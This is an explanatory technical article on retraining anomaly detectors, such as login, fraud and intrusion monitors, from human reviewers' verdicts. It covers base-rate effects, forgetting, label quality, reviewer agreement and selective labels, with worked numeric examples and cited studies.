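# Using human feedback to correct and retrain anomaly detectors without losing earlier learning

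## How an anomaly detector is corrected by its reviewers

An anomaly detector is a program that searches many cases, nearly all of them ordinary, and picks out the few that look unusual enough for a person to check. Banks use them on card payments, factories on photographs of finished parts, and security teams on logins and network traffic. A reviewer checks the flagged cases and decides what each one was, and many organisations use those decisions to correct the detector. The corrections can also make the detector worse at things it already did well, often without anyone noticing, and most of the difficulty is in avoiding this.

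Most detectors learn only from normal cases and treat large departures from them as suspect. This suits the field because normal examples are plentiful and anomalies are scarce, as Faber, Corizzo and colleagues (2023) note in *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection*. Other detectors also train on labelled anomalies, and these generally find only the kinds of anomaly in their training data. Still others combine several detectors into one. In *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery*, Das, Islam and colleagues (2019) multiply each member's score by a weight and add up the results.

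### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

An anomaly score is a number that is higher for more unusual cases. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) defines a perfect detector as one that scores every anomaly higher than every normal case. With real detectors, the scores of the two groups overlap, so someone has to pick a threshold. The detector flags each case that scores at or above the threshold, and a flagged case is called an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal cases.

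Take a login monitor that sees 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are intrusions. Each event ends up in one of four places:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (100) | 80 true alerts | 20 misses |
| Normal event (999,900) | about 1,000 false alarms | about 998,900 rightly left alone |

Recall is the share of all anomalies that the detector flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are anomalies, here 80 out of about 1,080, or roughly 7%. About 13 of every 14 alerts are false alarms even though the detector flags only 0.1% of normal events, because 0.1% of nearly a million events is ten times the number of intrusions.

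*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers at most two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag at most about 1 in 100,000 normal records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At a hundred false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to respond to them.

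Those inputs were assumptions, but later measurements are no more favourable. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts collected over four years by the security centre of an American supercomputing facility. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to a successful attack, far below the 7% calculated from the assumed inputs.

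Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is useless here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score about 99.99%, higher than the login monitor's 99.9%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects to accuracy on similar grounds and adds that researchers do not agree on what "false alarm rate" means. Some divide the false alarms by all normal cases, which gives 0.1% for the login monitor, while others divide them by all alerts, which gives 93%.

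Much of the research also reports AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but is a weakness when running one. The login monitor's AUROC is about 0.90 if intrusions are scattered evenly among the normal events on each side of the threshold. If false alarms then double to 2,000 a day, precision falls from 7.4% to 3.8% and the reviewers' queue nearly doubles, but AUROC drops by only 0.0005.

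Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, warn that AUROC is insensitive to absolute numbers of errors. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that AUROC is not misleading when events are rare, because it and precision measure different things. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, and a team with a thousand alerts to read also needs to know the precision.

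### One false alarm, from alert to release

An accountant finishing the quarter's books logs in from home at 23:40. The monitor has rarely seen that account active at night, so it gives the login a score above the alert threshold. A reviewer opens the alert, sees a known laptop and a familiar address, perhaps calls the accountant, and records the login as normal. The other possible verdicts are anomaly and undecided. Erbacher uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At that rate, the reviewer spends five minutes on this alert, and the whole day's alerts take 90 hours of work.

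A verdict that is easy to reach can still be ambiguous as a training label. In the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied, at least 27% came from real attacks that had failed, and 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, in which the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate business reason. An analyst can close a benign trigger as normal, but it is a less clear training example because the same pattern without the business reason might be an attack. Yang and colleagues regard both groups as label noise for any system that learns from them.

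The team then updates the deployed detector, which can mean anything from changing a threshold to retraining it fully. The team could raise the threshold a little, or write an exception for the accountant. If the monitor combines several detectors, the team could give less weight to the one that counts off-hours logins. Das and colleagues use the same example, noting that this signal may stop being relevant once staff work from home. The team could also retrain the monitor with the login labelled normal. With some detectors, it could skip retraining and edit the stored examples of normal behaviour, as *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) proposes. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts such updates by whether they change the training data, the loss function (the quantity that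 training tries to minimise) or the model's parameters.

All of these changes affect more than the one harmless login. If 15 of the 80 intrusions the monitor catches each day happen at night, a change that reduces alerts for night logins may make it miss some of those 15. Even the exception for a single account would apply to an intruder using that account at midnight.

Before releasing an updated monitor, the team runs the old and new versions on the same past cases, including known intrusions, and looks for any that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the results are acceptable, the new version goes live. Its scores then determine which cases trigger alerts, and therefore which ones the reviewers judge next.

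*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the software services behind an automated parking application. An expert can confirm or correct each flag, three statistical tests check for changes in the data, and a person decides when to retrain. After a real software update, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised it to 0.65 on the new data, and the retrained system scored 0.69 on data from before the update.

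That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single testbed, and the researchers used the true labels in place of expert verdicts, so the experiment did not include reviewer errors. Retraining also treats every flag that the expert has not confirmed as a false alarm. If a security team left half its alerts unread, this rule would train the detector to ignore real intrusions among them.

### Three ways a detector gets worse

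The problem in the parking system was drift, a change over time in what normal cases or anomalies look like. Drift can happen without anyone making a mistake. If a firm lets its staff work from home, midnight logins become ordinary, and a monitor trained on last year's habits raises hundreds of false alarms. Attackers change their methods too. Updating the detector with recent cases helps, but going back to an older version does not, because that version also learned from outdated conditions.

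An update can also overwrite earlier learning, which researchers call forgetting. Suppose the team retrains the monitor on the accountant's verdict and several hundred like it, and the monitor stops flagging all night logins, including those by intruders. The older version still works, so the team can restore it or repeat the update with earlier cases in the training data.

Something similar happens to detectors that don't learn. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked changes to a public collection of hand-written detection rules. Its maintainers respond to false alarms by adding exclusions, which are conditions under which a rule raises no alert. The study counted 1,642 exclusions added and 304 withdrawn, and estimated that 86.7% remain in force after three years. Each exclusion was reasonable when it was written, but together they narrow what the rules can detect.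 The study measured only the text of the rules, so it is unknown how many attacks are missed as a result.

Bad verdicts are another problem. Some are wrong. Others are right but unrepresentative, because reviewers mostly see alerts. The login monitor's 20 daily misses therefore produce no verdicts, a problem known as selective labels. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks with their alerts and found that four were undetectable from network alerts, so even flawless review of those alerts would have missed them. A verdict may also be influenced by the detector's own output, as when a reviewer sees a low score and closes the case, which produces a contaminated label. More retraining on bad verdicts makes the problem worse. The team needs to review a sample of verdicts again and check some cases that the detector never flagged.

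These remedies can interfere with each other. Mixing in earlier cases protects against forgetting, but after drift some of those cases reflect what used to be normal, and if their verdicts were wrong, the detector learns the errors again. A team therefore has to find out which problem it has, and running the old version alongside the new one helps a lot. If the old version also does badly on this month's cases, drift is the likely reason. If the old version still handles last year's cases and the new one does not, the update caused the problem. Neither comparison reveals wrong verdicts, because both treat the verdicts as correct. To find those errors, someone has to review cases again without seeing the earlier decision or the score.

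### Why training on new cases erases old ones

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by when computing a score. It uses the same weights for old and new cases. Training runs cases through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those cases. For example, one weight might set how much a midnight login adds to the score. Training on past intrusions raised that weight. If the team now trains on 500 verdicts of "normal" for staff working late, each verdict lowers it a little. With no old intrusions in the batch, nothing offsets those decreases.

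The network starts from weights θ that made the old loss ℓ_old(θ) small. Training on new data alone reduces ℓ_new(θ) but does nothing to keep ℓ_old(θ) small. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the resulting model typically does well on the new task but no longer does well on the old one.

Experiments published from 1989 onward showed that even a little training on new cases can make a neural network drastically worse on old ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the thousands of small changes made during new training might cancel out in their effect on old cases. The same network can learn both if old and new cases are interleaved in training, so lack of room is not the cause of the forgetting. Companies therefore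 often retrain from scratch on all their data, which is expensive. A cheaper method, replay, mixes a stored sample of earlier cases into the training data.

Faber and colleagues measured forgetting in anomaly detectors. They divided data from computer networks and power plants into several patterns of normal behaviour, then updated each detector on one pattern at a time, using only the newest data. On wind-power data, a neural detector's AUROC for the first pattern fell from 1 to 0.51, then recovered to 0.96 after the detector learned the third pattern, apparently because the third resembled the first. After the fifth pattern, it was 0.69.

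Another detector in the same experiment has no network weights and scores a case by how sparse its neighbourhood is. Its AUROC for the first pattern fell from 0.99 to 0.41, which is worse than chance and means that old normal cases now scored higher than real anomalies more often than they scored lower. Any detector that refits itself to the latest data, not only a neural network, can forget in this way and score earlier normal behaviour as anomalous.

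A network may lose a behaviour before it loses the information behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), language models learned sequences generated by a grammar and were then trained further on sequences from a reduced version of it. They lost the old behaviour quickly, but the internal information supporting it deteriorated only after much longer training. This shouldn't be assumed to hold for anomaly detectors. If it does, a lost ability might be fairly quick to restore, though the detector would still miss intrusions until then.

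### What one average score can hide

On the wind-power data, the neural detector had an average AUROC of 0.71 across several settings and the patterns it had learned so far. But in the detailed results, its AUROC on the third pattern ended at 0.078, meaning that it rated normal cases of that kind as more anomalous than real anomalies more than nine times in ten.

Average recall can stay the same after an update even if the detector gets worse at catching one type of intrusion. Suppose 60 of the login monitor's 100 daily intrusions are password guessing and 40 use stolen passwords. Before the update, the monitor catches 50 of the password-guessing intrusions and 30 of the stolen-password ones. Afterward, it catches 58 and 22. Recall is 80% both times, but the monitor now misses 18 stolen-password logins a day instead of 10.

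When the average does fall, the drop alone doesn't reveal the cause. Precision might fall from 7% to 4% because of new working hours, a careless update, or a new reviewer who closes real intrusions as normal. Bad verdicts can even raise the score. If a team tests its monitor against verdicts from the same reviewers who supplied the training labels, a monitor that repeats their mistakes will score higher than one that gets those cases right.

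## Recording verdicts that can be used for training

When the reviewer closed the accountant's 23:40 login, the word "normal" went into the system. An engineer who retrains the monitor six months later needs more than that word. The engineer has to know what the monitor could see about the laptop, how far the score was above the threshold, and whether the reviewer phoned the accountant or cleared the alert because forty others were waiting. A usable record of that verdict might look like this:

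| Field | Entry for the accountant's login | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case as the detector saw it | Known laptop, familiar address, one night login in the past 90 days | Supplies the inputs for retraining |
| Detector version | 4.2 | Ties the score to the detector that produced it |
| Score and threshold | 0.83 against 0.80 | Shows how close the call was |
| Decision | Normal | Becomes the training label |
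| Reason | Quarter-end work | Helps separate harmless from merely permitted |
| Confidence | High | Lets the team set doubtful verdicts aside |
| Evidence consulted | Device register, phone call to the accountant | Shows what the reviewer did not check |
| Reviewer | Named account | Lets the team trace one person's errors |
| Time | Opened 23:52, decided 23:57 | Fixes which facts existed at the time |

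The team has to save the first field when the alert fires. If an engineer recalculates "night logins in the past 90 days" half a year later, the number will differ from the one the monitor used. The underlying logs may also be gone. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied periodically deletes some large connection logs to save space, and the researchers could not recover the alerts for two of 11 successful attacks because log entries were missing.

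An expert's reason for a verdict can also be used for training. Chen and colleagues describe datasets in which each case x has a label y and an extra item s that the training method can use, such as the features that mattered to the expert.

A reviewer's confidence is easy to record incorrectly because security software often has a confidence field that means something else. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for security records. *Incident Finding*, a guide to OCSF by the software company Tenzir, defines confidence as the accuracy of the rule that raised the alert. A team that copied this field into its training data would weight verdicts by the quality of the rule instead of how sure the reviewer was.

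Software can fill in the case, version, score, reviewer and time. The reviewer has to fill in the other four fields, and if that takes 30 seconds per alert, the login monitor's 1,080 daily alerts add nine hours of work a day to the existing 90. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes a much simpler option, a button with which users confirm or correct an output, and warns that even this can distract analysts from their analysis. Short menus for reason and confidence are probably the most a busy team will fill in honestly.

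### Why "closed" does not mean "normal"

A reviewer may close an alert because the login was harmless, because the security team has removed the intruder, or because another alert covers the same event. OCSF therefore records an incident's status and its verdict in separate fields. In the status codes for single alerts in Tenzir's *Detection Finding*, "suppressed" means that someone judged the alert benign or false, while "resolved" means that someone reviewed it and fixed the problem. An engineer who exported all suppressed and resolved alerts as normal examples would include intrusions that the team had dealt with.

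Recording usable verdicts matters more as companies automate alert handling. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past actions by closing alerts it classifies as benign and escalating critical ones.

Even a proper verdict field can have too few options. Google Cloud's *Enum Verdict (0.3.0)* offers only true positive, false positive and unspecified. AWS's *verificationState* adds a fourth option, "benign positive", for true positives that are expected, pose no threat, or both.

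Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found that security analysts draw this distinction themselves. One customer sold an item called a drop table, apparently a piece of furniture, and every sale set off a false alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. Other alarms correctly reported outdated versions of Java that companies knew about and had chosen to keep. The title comes from an analyst who said 99% of alarms were false positives, and the researchers concluded that most of those were benign triggers, like the Java alarms.

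A harmless case should be used as a normal training example only if the detector's inputs include what made it harmless. The accountant's known laptop and familiar address are among the monitor's inputs, so it can learn from them. But suppose the company hires testers to guess passwords on 300 accounts. These logins are harmless because of a contract, which the monitor has no access to. If reviewers record them as normal, retraining teaches the monitor to accept password guessing. Reviewers need a separate category for activity that is real but permitted, and the team should keep those cases out of the normal examples.

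Failed attacks cause a similar problem. Yang and colleagues point out that labelling them "benign" teaches a detector to accept malicious patterns, while labelling them "malicious" teaches it to raise more alerts that nobody needs to act on. Many security teams nevertheless group them with everything else they dismiss. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial centre where junior analysts either escalate or dismiss each alert. The dismissed alerts include false positives, harmless scans, minor policy violations and failed attacks. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but "dismissed" is a poor training label because it covers such different events.

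Even skilled reviewers cannot resolve some cases. Yang and colleagues worked through their alerts with two of the centre's own analysts and still could not determine the cause of 24%, partly because other departments ran legitimate scanners without telling the security team. OCSF has an "insufficient data" verdict for such cases, and lmodel's *EvidencesVerdictIdEnum* lists the same option for single pieces of evidence. Without this option, reviewers have to guess, and the quickest guess is whichever verdict closes the alert.

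A workable list of verdicts for the login monitor would be intrusion, failed attempt, permitted, normal and undecided. Leaving undecided cases out of training is safer than inventing labels for them, but they are often the hardest cases, so a detector tested without them will look better than it is.

### How reviewers reach their verdicts

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 11 agreed that they sometimes rely on experience and intuition rather than on alerts to detect attacks. The interviews suggest that a reviewer's employer affects whether they err towards passing on alarms or dismissing them. Analysts who monitor outside customers said they pass on doubtful alarms to be safe, partly for fear of fines. Some centres judge analysts by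 the tickets they close, which encourages them to dismiss doubtful alarms. Verdicts from these two kinds of team are therefore not interchangeable as training data.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how often analysts are right, which interviews cannot show. Twelve analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC) each had 30 minutes to judge six cases from the centre's past alarms with their usual tools. That is about five minutes per case, similar to the login monitor's reviewers. They decided correctly in 60 of 72 instances (83%), but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, eleven analysts correctly judged that an alarm set off by developer activity was false, but only one could explain why.

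The reason field is therefore much less reliable than the decision field, at least when reviewers write it freely under time pressure. Some explanations only repeated the name of the alert. The researchers acknowledge that analysts may have known the reason but explained it poorly, and all 12 analysts worked at one centre. Even so, a correct verdict can come with a wrong reason, and methods that train on reviewers' reasons should account for this.

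Confidence did not predict accuracy well either. One of the three weakest participants was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes. A team should check that confident reviewers are right more often before it gives confident verdicts more weight in training.

The study also shows that a single case can fit more than one category. It lists one case as a false positive because the traffic was a routine Windows connectivity check, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced such traffic. Scoring it as a true alarm would lower the analysts' accuracy from 83% to 75%.

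Participants often complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the company's list of devices. Kersten and colleagues watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud. The analysts looked at the affected computer's behaviour in 97% of investigations but often skipped other information. They looked at evidence about the attack itself in 58%, at what the alert's rule was meant to detect in 53%, and at related alerts in 48%.

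The researchers then built a checklist into the alert screen that filled in some of this information automatically. Four other analysts used it for 36 investigations, and their rates for each of the four kinds of evidence ranged from 86% to 100%. The comparison covered information and effort, not accuracy. But in an earlier evaluation of the same investigation steps, analysts who followed them had 167% higher odds of a correct verdict, which would raise an analyst's accuracy from 80% to about 91%. Such a checklist could also record which evidence analysts consulted, without extra typing.

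### What a 2% error rate does

Suppose the login monitor's reviewers are far better than Moosmann's participants and get only 2% of alerts wrong. Each day, on average, they record 20 of 1,000 false alarms as intrusions and 1.6 of 80 intrusions as normal. About one in five of the 98.4 cases recorded as intrusions is then wrong, compared with only about one in 600 of the 981.6 recorded as normal.

Errors in the intrusion pile tend to come to light, though a team going by those proportions might spend all its effort on cleaning them up. A mistaken intrusion verdict starts a response, and whoever resets the password and calls the employee soon finds out that nothing happened. These errors also teach the monitor to raise more false alarms, but reviewers see those alarms and can correct them.

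When a reviewer wrongly dismisses an intrusion, the investigation ends while the intruder is still inside. If the team then retrains on that verdict, the monitor learns to score similar intrusions lower. Once their scores fall below the threshold, they raise no alerts, so reviewers can't notice the mistake. At 1.6 wrong dismissals a day, 584 mislabeled intrusions accumulate in a year. These are unlikely to be a random sample, because reviewers are more likely to dismiss intrusions that resemble ordinary work. If all of them involve stolen passwords, and the monitor catches 30 intrusions of that type a day, reviewers mislabel over 5% of them.

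Two per cent may also be optimistic. Two of Moosmann's six cases were undisputed threats, and of the 24 decisions on them, four were wrong and one was blank. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the American retailer Target, whose new detection tool flagged the malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data in 2013. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

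### Measuring agreement between reviewers

A team rarely knows the true answer for each alert, so a common check is to have two people judge the same cases independently and see how often they agree. With rare anomalies, the simple percentage is misleading. Take 100 of the login monitor's alerts, of which about seven should be intrusions:

| | Reviewer B: intrusion | Reviewer B: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
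| Reviewer A: intrusion | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer A: normal | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two agreed on 90 alerts, nearly all of which both found harmless. At least one of them saw an intrusion in 12 alerts, and they agreed on only two of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random. Here both reviewers would say "intrusion" by chance in 0.07 × 0.07 of cases and "normal" in 0.93 × 0.93, so p_e is about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

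Kappa can also mislead, because it depends heavily on how rare the anomalies are. Two reviewers who each make independent errors 2% of the time will agree on 96% of cases, however rare the anomalies are. On the login monitor's alerts, 7.4% of which are intrusions, their kappa is 0.76. On events drawn at random from the full million, where one in 10,000 is an intrusion, their kappa would be 0.005, because almost every "intrusion" verdict would be a mistake. A team should compare kappa only between samples with similar shares of anomalies, and publish the table beside it.

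Published studies often report only raw agreement. Kersten and colleagues report 88% agreement between the two researchers who coded their transcripts, and Moosmann and colleagues report consensus on 82% of codes. Both figures are for researchers classifying what analysts said or wrote, so they don't measure how well analysts agree on alerts.

### Finding the wrong verdicts

Having a second person review every alert would double the login monitor's 90 daily hours of review. It would expose slips and differences of interpretation, but a disagreement doesn't show who is right, so the team also needs adjudication, in which a senior reviewer settles the disputed cases. If each reviewer errs 2% of the time, they would disagree on about 42 alerts a day, and settling those at 15 minutes each would add more than ten hours.

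If errors were independent, both reviewers would misjudge the same alert less than once every two days. But real errors cluster on certain alerts. All 12 of Moosmann's participants judged the routine scan correctly, while three misjudged the blocked connection to an attacker's server. When the evidence is misleading, a second reviewer is likely to make the same mistake as the first, and adjudicators won't catch it because they see only the cases on which reviewers disagree.

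Re-reviewing only a sample takes less time. Checking a tenth of the "normal" verdicts takes about eight hours a day, but would turn up a dismissed intrusion only about once every six days. A sample of this size is useful for estimating the error rate and spotting a reviewer who needs training, but it would leave most of the wrong verdicts in the data.

Seeded test cases, whose answers the team knows in advance, can catch errors that all the reviewers share. To create theirs, Kersten and colleagues replayed traffic from ten attacks into the centre's sensors with altered times and addresses, without attacking any real machine. This produced 22 alerts, which they mixed with 178 genuine ones. If the login monitor's team added 20 seeded intrusions a day, reviewing them would take 100 minutes a day. After 25 days, reviewers with a 2% error rate would have wrongly dismissed about ten of the 500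 seeded intrusions, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1% and 4%.

Most of the effort in seeding goes into building convincing cases, which test only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include. The team also has to mark the seeded cases in a field that reviewers cannot see and remove them before training. For the login monitor, the team could reasonably combine daily seeded intrusions with a second review of a small sample, and adjudicate disagreements and any verdict that would dismiss a high-scoring case. The second reviewer should not see the score, since it can sway the verdict.

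### What giving feedback does to the reviewer

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who corrected a system trusted it less, even when it improved. They showed 153 online participants three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and planted the errors.

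In three of the experiment's six conditions, participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, with a 45-second pause to make this believable. In the other three, participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. In each set of three, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% in one condition, stayed at 80% in another, and fell from 90% to 70% in the third. Every participant saw 90 images, 18 of them faulty.

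Participants who gave corrections rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, with no sign that this depended on whether the system improved. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in perceived accuracy and 5% in trust, but both were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember an error they fixed better than a correct result they confirmed.

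Participants who saw accuracy rise reported more improvement than those who saw it stay level or fall, but giving corrections lowered participants' overall estimates of accuracy. A team that asks its reviewers whether the login monitor is any good may therefore get an overly pessimistic answer, and should instead measure an update's effect on known cases. It is uncertain how far the result applies to security work, because the participants were crowd workers who spent about 14 minutes on an easy task and had to give feedback on every image. Professional reviewers work with the same detector for months and mostly see its false alarms.

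### Guarding against dishonest verdicts

Someone could also deliberately submit false verdicts to make a detector ignore activity it should flag. The first safeguard is to accept verdicts only from authenticated reviewers, each with a personal account. Shared logins make it impossible to find and withdraw everything one person submitted, and any limit per reviewer is useless if one person can act as several reviewers.

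The second is to require another person's approval for verdicts with a large effect. A team can find these by training trial versions of the monitor with and without a group of verdicts and comparing how well they detect past intrusions. If 30 "normal" verdicts about one account make the trial version miss intrusions that the current monitor catches, someone other than the original reviewer should examine them before they are used for training.

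The team should also limit how much any one source can change the detector. Ninety hours of daily review is work for about 12 people, so each would normally supply around 8% of the verdicts. A cap of 10% per reviewer in any training batch would rarely affect honest work. Repeated verdicts about the same account or device should count as one, or close to it, because a single busy account could otherwise dominate the batch. These limits also reduce the harm from honest mistakes, such as when a new reviewer misunderstands one type of alert and dismisses it every time.

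## Choosing which cases people review

The login monitor's reviewers read only its alerts, so they can correct about 7,000 false alarms a week but almost none of its 140 misses. They catch a missed intrusion only if they happen to find it while following up a related alert. Recall calculated from their verdicts would be nearly 100%, because the monitor flagged almost every intrusion on record.

Researchers in other fields met this problem of selective labels first. Medical researchers call it verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, a hospital's records can't show how often the first examination misses the disease. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail,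 nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial, which is what the courts' risk-scoring tools are meant to predict.

Retraining a model only on labelled cases can leave it badly wrong about the others. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model multiplies a case's single feature, x, by a positive number, and people learn the outcome only if the result is at least zero. Only cases with x = 1 qualify, and they all have the outcome 1. A new model that predicted 1 for every case would fit these records perfectly, however wrong it was about the rest.

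### What each kind of case teaches

People who review the highest-scoring cases find the most anomalies, along with the detector's most confident false alarms. But the attacks they find are mostly of kinds that the detector already scores highly, and the normal cases they see are unusual ones.

A small change would flip the detector's decision on cases nearest the threshold, so reviewing them helps a team decide where the threshold should be. If the team looks just below the threshold as well as just above it, it will also find a few anomalies the detector missed. Only random cases represent the whole stream. Most of them add little to retraining because the detector already scores them correctly, but they can reveal a change in behaviour far from the threshold, where nobody would otherwise look.

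In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) measured how the share of fraudulent cards varied with their model's score. About 0.13% of cards in their data were fraudulent. The share was 62% among cards scoring above 0.99, but only 0.35% among those scoring between 0.49 and 0.51, where the model was least certain.

One study compared ways of choosing 100 cases a day for investigators, using 12 million card payments from 60 days. The baseline used all 100 checks on the highest-scoring payments. Using five of the checks on random payments instead made the alerts significantly less precise, and using five on the most uncertain payments brought no improvement. This is a weak test of random checking, because five a day for 60 days is only 300 payments, which would contain less than one fraud on average at a fraud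 rate of 0.2%. Precision among the top 100 alerts is also a poor measure of how well a detector finds fraud that scores low.

The best method in that comparison needed no extra reviewing. Investigators still checked the 100 highest scores, and the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked payments, labelled as genuine, to each day's training data. Precision improved by 5.84%. The labels were guesses, but nearly all were right because fraud is so rare. If the login monitor's team did the same with 1,000 unflagged events a day, it would mislabel about seven intrusions a year, far fewer than the 584 that reviewers with a 2% error rate would wrongly dismiss. The extra cases give the monitor more examples of ordinary logins, but they can't help it recognise a new attack.

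A team looking for new attacks might do better to review cases unlike anything in the training data than cases near the threshold. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) gives two reasons a model may be uncertain: the evidence is ambiguous and even investigators disagree about the case, or the training data contains too few similar examples. New kinds of fraud are more likely to turn up among cases of the second kind, but a score near the threshold doesn't show which reason applies.

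Reviewers may also resist checking cases that are probably normal. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues argue in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that investigators would ignore such requests, because each check of a probably genuine payment leaves a riskier one unexamined. A team that wants these checks done has to set aside reviewers' time for them, and could mix the sampled cases into the ordinary queue without marking them.

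### Looking for misses below the threshold

Suppose the login monitor's team reviews 100 random unflagged events a day, which takes a little over eight hours. Of the 998,920 unflagged events, 20 are intrusions, so each day's sample has about a 0.2% chance of containing one. The team would find one missed intrusion about every 500 days, or every 4,200 hours of reviewing.

Suppose that 15 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged events. If the team draws its 100 cases at random from those 10,000, it finds 0.15 misses a day on average, or about one a week. Each miss then takes 56 hours of review to find, instead of 4,200. The improvement depends on the monitor scoring its misses fairly high. If the misses were scattered evenly among the unflagged events, the top 10,000 would contain only 0.2 of them on average, and sampling from those events would find no more misses than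 sampling from all the unflagged events.

Because the draw is random, the team can also estimate how many misses it didn't find. Each of the 10,000 events had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each reviewed event represents 100 events and gets a weight of 100. In 100 days the team would find about 15 misses. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 1,500 misses, or 15 a day, which is correct. Reviewing the 100 events just below the threshold every day might turn up more misses, but it wouldn't allow this estimate, because the other 9,900 events would have no chance of selection.

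The estimate of daily misses takes many days to become accurate. A single day's reviews almost always give an estimate of either 0 or 100. After 20 days, there is still a 5% chance that the team has found no misses, and after 100 days, the typical error is about four misses a day.

It also leaves out the five misses that score below the top 10,000. Counting only the other 15, the team would estimate recall at 80 out of 95, or 84%, instead of the true 80%. Adding a few random checks of the remaining 988,920 events hardly helps. At ten checks a day, the team would expect to find one such miss every 54 years. After a year without finding any, the team could say with 95% confidence only that there are no more than about 800 such misses a day.

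Random checks therefore can't measure recall precisely when anomalies are this rare, so a team should report a range. For rare, severe losses, *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of true risks consistent with the observed outcomes, then ranks further checks by how much each would narrow that range relative to its cost.

The team needs other ways to find attacks that the detector scores low. Seeded test cases cover attacks that somebody has thought of. Reviewers can also search the logs, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* calls guided learning. The team can help by letting them query the same features that the detector uses. An analyst who has just read about a new way of stealing passwords might look for it directly, regardless of the detector's scores. Cases found this way make good training examples, but the team doesn't know how likely each one was to be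 selected, so it can't weight them or use them to estimate recall.

### Letting through payments that a model would block

Stripe, which processes online payments, has the opposite problem. It learns which of the payments it allowed were fraudulent when cardholders dispute them. If it blocks a payment, no one finds out whether it was fraudulent.

The more fraud a detector blocks, the less remains for later models to learn from. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about Stripe's system, warned that models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect the fraud that their predecessors had stopped. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, described a model trained a year after the first one was deployed. It used the same features and algorithm but did much worse in validation. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat,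 but Manapat attributed the large drop to the first model's blocking. An earlier talk by Manapat with the same title noted that a new model is also biased towards the kinds of fraud the old one did not block.

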